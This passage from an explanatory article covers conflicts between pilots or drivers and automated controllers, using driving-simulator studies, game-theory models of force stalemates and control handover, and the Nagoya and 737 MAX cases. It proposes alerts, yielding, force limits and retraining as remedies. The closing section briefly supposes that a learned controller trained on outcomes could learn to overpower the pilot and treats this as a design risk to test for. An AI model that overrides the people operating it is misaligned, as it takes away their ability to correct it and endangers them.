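In another mode, the guidance strengthened with grip. Ten men aged 20 to 25 made double lane changes at 50 km/h in a moving simulator with these two modes, two fixed guidance strengths and no guidance.

| | Driver's torque (N·m) | Error after first lane change (m) | Grip (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.10 | 0.44 | 8.1 |
| Fixed, strength 1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 8.7 |
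| Fixed, strength 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 7.9 |
| Weakens with grip | 0.66 | 0.28 | 7.6 |
| Strengthens with grip | 0.88 | 0.41 | 7.9 |

Average error was lowest with the guidance that weakened as drivers gripped harder, but its advantage over the strong fixed guidance wasn't significant. Wang and colleagues expected drivers to change their grip as they and the guidance adapted to each other, but found no significant difference in grip between the modes. They suggest that drivers may need more time to adapt. Each driver made only five double lane changes in each mode.

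This was also a weak test of yielding, because average grip was only about 8% of maximum. At that grip, the formula gives a guidance strength of about 0.92, so for most of the drive this mode was almost the same as the strong fixed one. It could have yielded noticeably only during brief, hard squeezes. Drivers reported significantly less effort with it than without guidance, but their overall workload scores didn't differ significantly between modes.

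### Why neither side stops pushing

Game theory studies situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the other does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither party can do better by changing only its own. Treating a conflict as a game helps explain why it can last.

Suppose the pilot and controller each choose a force, and the aircraft's position is the sum of the two. Each has a cost for missing its target and another for effort:

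pilot's cost = (x − 1)² + 0.1 · (pilot's force)²

controller's cost = (x + 1)² + 0.1 · (controller's force)²

At equilibrium, the pilot pushes with a force of +10 and the controller with −10, as in the opening stalemate. The aircraft stays at 0, and each side's cost is 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11. If both stopped pushing, the aircraft would still be at 0 and each side's cost would fall to 1. But if only the controller stopped, the pilot's force would move the aircraft to +10 and raise the controller's cost to 121.

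If the controller could commit in advance to staying out, and the pilot knew it, the pilot would need a force of only 0.91 and the controller's cost would be about 3.6. That is lower than the controller's cost when the two fight to a draw. This is a reason to settle who yields before the flight, instead of leaving each side to work out its best response during the conflict.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, model a different question, namely when control should change hands. They adapted earlier models in which an attacker and a defender compete to control a system, but gave the human and the controller a common cost. Only one of them has control at a time, and at each step either can request a change or do nothing:

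- If the human has control, it passes to the controller only when both request the change.
- If the controller has control and both request a change, it passes to the human.
- If the controller has control and only the human requests a change, the takeover succeeds with probability p.

Each request also has a cost. Suppose the controller is flying, and the expected future cost is 10 if it continues and 4 if the pilot takes over. A request costs the pilot's side 2 and the controller's side 1, and p is 0.25. The total expected cost for each combination is then:

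| | Controller does nothing | Controller requests a change |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot does nothing | 10 | 11 |
| Pilot requests control | 10.5 | 7 |

Clearly, both should request the change. But if neither does, either one would raise the cost by acting alone, so doing nothing is also an equilibrium. Banik and Hovakimyan describe their equilibrium strategies as unique, but this example has two, and a system could get stuck in the worse one. A more reliable override removes the problem, because the pilot gains by acting alone when p is above one third. With a disconnect button that always works (p = 1), the pilot can cut the cost from 10 to 6 without the controller's cooperation.

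For systems with linear equations and quadratic costs, the method can compute takeover strategies efficiently. In one numerical example, the human corrected errors faster than the controller but had a higher usage cost. The controller took control and kept it when p was 0.4, but the human took control near the start when p was 0.7. In another example, a vehicle followed a straight road, a bend and another straight. The controller handled the bend under one set of assumptions, and the human drove most of the way under another. The strategy therefore depends heavily on costs and probabilities that the designer has to estimate. Banik and Hovakimyan tested it only in calculations, without people or a real vehicle.

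The model also leaves out the kind of conflict that caused the Airbus accidents, because the human and controller take turns and so can't push against each other. A second version allows them to have different costs, but its solution requires them to agree exactly on how much better or worse it would be for the other to have control. The opening example fails this condition because each side rates its own control as better. Banik and Hovakimyan cite other game-theoretic work that comes closer to a physical struggle, including models of how a person and a robot exchange forces during a shared task.

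### Showing what the controller is doing

If an alert had led the pilot in the opening example to disconnect after two seconds instead of ten, the aircraft would have overshot to about +3 instead of +11. The Nagoya crew had no such alert. On the A300, the trim made a sound when a pilot moved it with the switches but not when the autopilot did, and no light showed that the aircraft was out of trim. The NTSB concluded that an alert about the moving stabiliser, or an automatic disconnect when the pilot pushed, would probably have prevented the crash.

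An alert has to give the pilot useful information, though. The Nagoya crew could see that the aircraft was in go-around mode, and the captain said so, but they didn't seem to understand what the mode was doing to the stabiliser or how to get out of it. On the 737 MAX, the trim wheels beside the pilots' knees turned visibly and noisily whenever MCAS moved the stabiliser, but the crews were also dealing with several other warnings caused by the same faulty sensor.

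The display could show a learned controller's target path and any trim it has built up. With a message such as "Controller trimming nose up, press button to disconnect", the pilot can see what is happening and what to do. The display can't reliably show why the network chose that path, but a pilot in a conflict can do without the reason for a few seconds.

### Yielding to a steady push

A controller can also detect the conflict and give way. If the controller in the opening example disconnected after three seconds of opposition, the aircraft would overshoot to about +4. If it faded out over the next few seconds, the overshoot would be closer to +3, because the pilot would have time to ease off.

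The steering assistance by Nishimura and colleagues detects opposition by multiplying each party's torque by the car's sideways speed and averaging the result over a short time. The average is positive for a party that pushes in the direction the car is moving and negative for one that pushes against it. If the driver's average is positive and the assistance's is negative, the driver is changing lanes against resistance, so the system weakens its guidance. When the guidance drops below 30% of its normal strength, the system switches its target to the next lane and starts helping with the lane change.

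Five young men in each of two scenarios tested the yielding system in a desktop simulator. Drivers kept closer to the centre of the lane with the assistance, with an average error in the longer scenario of 0.19 metres, compared with 0.34 metres without it. But they didn't find lane changes easier. In the longer scenario, the peak torque they applied was 2.30 N·m with the system and 1.80 N·m without assistance. They had to fight the system briefly before it gave way. With so few drivers, the difference is only suggestive.

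The detection method also has a blind spot. In a perfect stalemate the sideways speed is zero, so both results are zero, which the system classifies as cooperation led by the driver. It would therefore miss the opening example altogether. It also can't distinguish a driver who is following the guidance from one who is resisting it and losing, because that would require measuring the force in the driver's muscles. A simple alternative is to measure how much of the two commands cancels out:

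opposition = |u_pilot| + |u_controller| − |u_pilot + u_controller|

After ten seconds of the stalemate, this is 10 + 10 − 0 = 20. If the commands were +3 and +2, it would be 3 + 2 − 5 = 0.

The controller should not yield when it is right. Mbanisi and colleagues describe work by Muslim and Itoh on a driver who starts to overtake without noticing a vehicle in the blind spot that the assistance system has detected. A controller that always yields to a firm push would allow the collision. A separate safety filter could block that manoeuvre while the controller yields on everything else, provided the filter can detect the other vehicle.

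### Limiting force and trim

All three driving systems built by Mbanisi's and Wang's teams limited the motor's torque to 5 N·m so that the driver could overpower it. In the opening example, limiting the controller's command to 3 has a similar effect. After three seconds, the pilot's command exceeds the controller's and the aircraft starts to move towards +1. It swings between 0 and +2, as it would if the pilot were flying alone. If the pilot disconnects the controller later, the aircraft overshoots to between +3 and +5, however long the conflict has lasted.

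But the limit has to cover everything the controller can move. At Nagoya, the first officer could hold the column forward against the autopilot, so a lower limit on the force he felt wouldn't have helped. The danger came from the stabiliser, which was moving towards the end of its travel. MCAS was limited to 2.5° of stabiliser movement per activation, but it could activate repeatedly, and the movements added up.

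Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose gets too high, and never trims further than the pilots can counter with the column. A learned controller needs the same kind of limit on its total effect, enforced outside the network, because a limit on each command would still let it repeat a small mistake 50 times a second.

Torque limits make it possible for a person to override the controller, but not easy. In the simulated goal conflict, the tense driver's shoulder load was almost eight times as high as when the driver and the assistance had the same goal, even though the 5 N·m limit was in place throughout.

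### Retraining on disagreements

After a flight, engineers can train the controller on recordings of moments when the pilot opposed it. This could remove recurring conflicts, such as those that arise when the controller always turns later than the pilot. Smith and colleagues improved their robot-arm policy through similar retraining, but they didn't measure whether people fought it less.

However, the recorded commands can be misleading. Ten seconds into the stalemate, the pilot is commanding +10 but only wants to reach +1. A policy trained to imitate this command would fly far past the target. A policy trained on the combined command would learn to stay still, because the sum is zero. Aronson and Short found that people exaggerate their inputs to overcome unwanted assistance, which suggests that this would be a problem with real pilots too. Commands from the first moments of a disagreement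 are probably a better guide to what the pilot wanted, because the pilot hasn't yet started to compensate for the controller.

Engineers also need to find out whether the pilot or the controller was right in each disagreement. If they train the controller as though the pilot was always right, it will learn to give way to a disoriented pilot as readily as to an alert one. If they train it only on outcomes, it may learn to push harder, because flights on which it overpowered the pilot and landed safely will count as successes. Penalising opposition as well as bad landings would discourage this, but too large a penalty would produce a controller that never opposes the pilot. Engineers could test for both problems by pairing the retrained controller with simulated pilots who are sometimes wrong and checking when it gives way.
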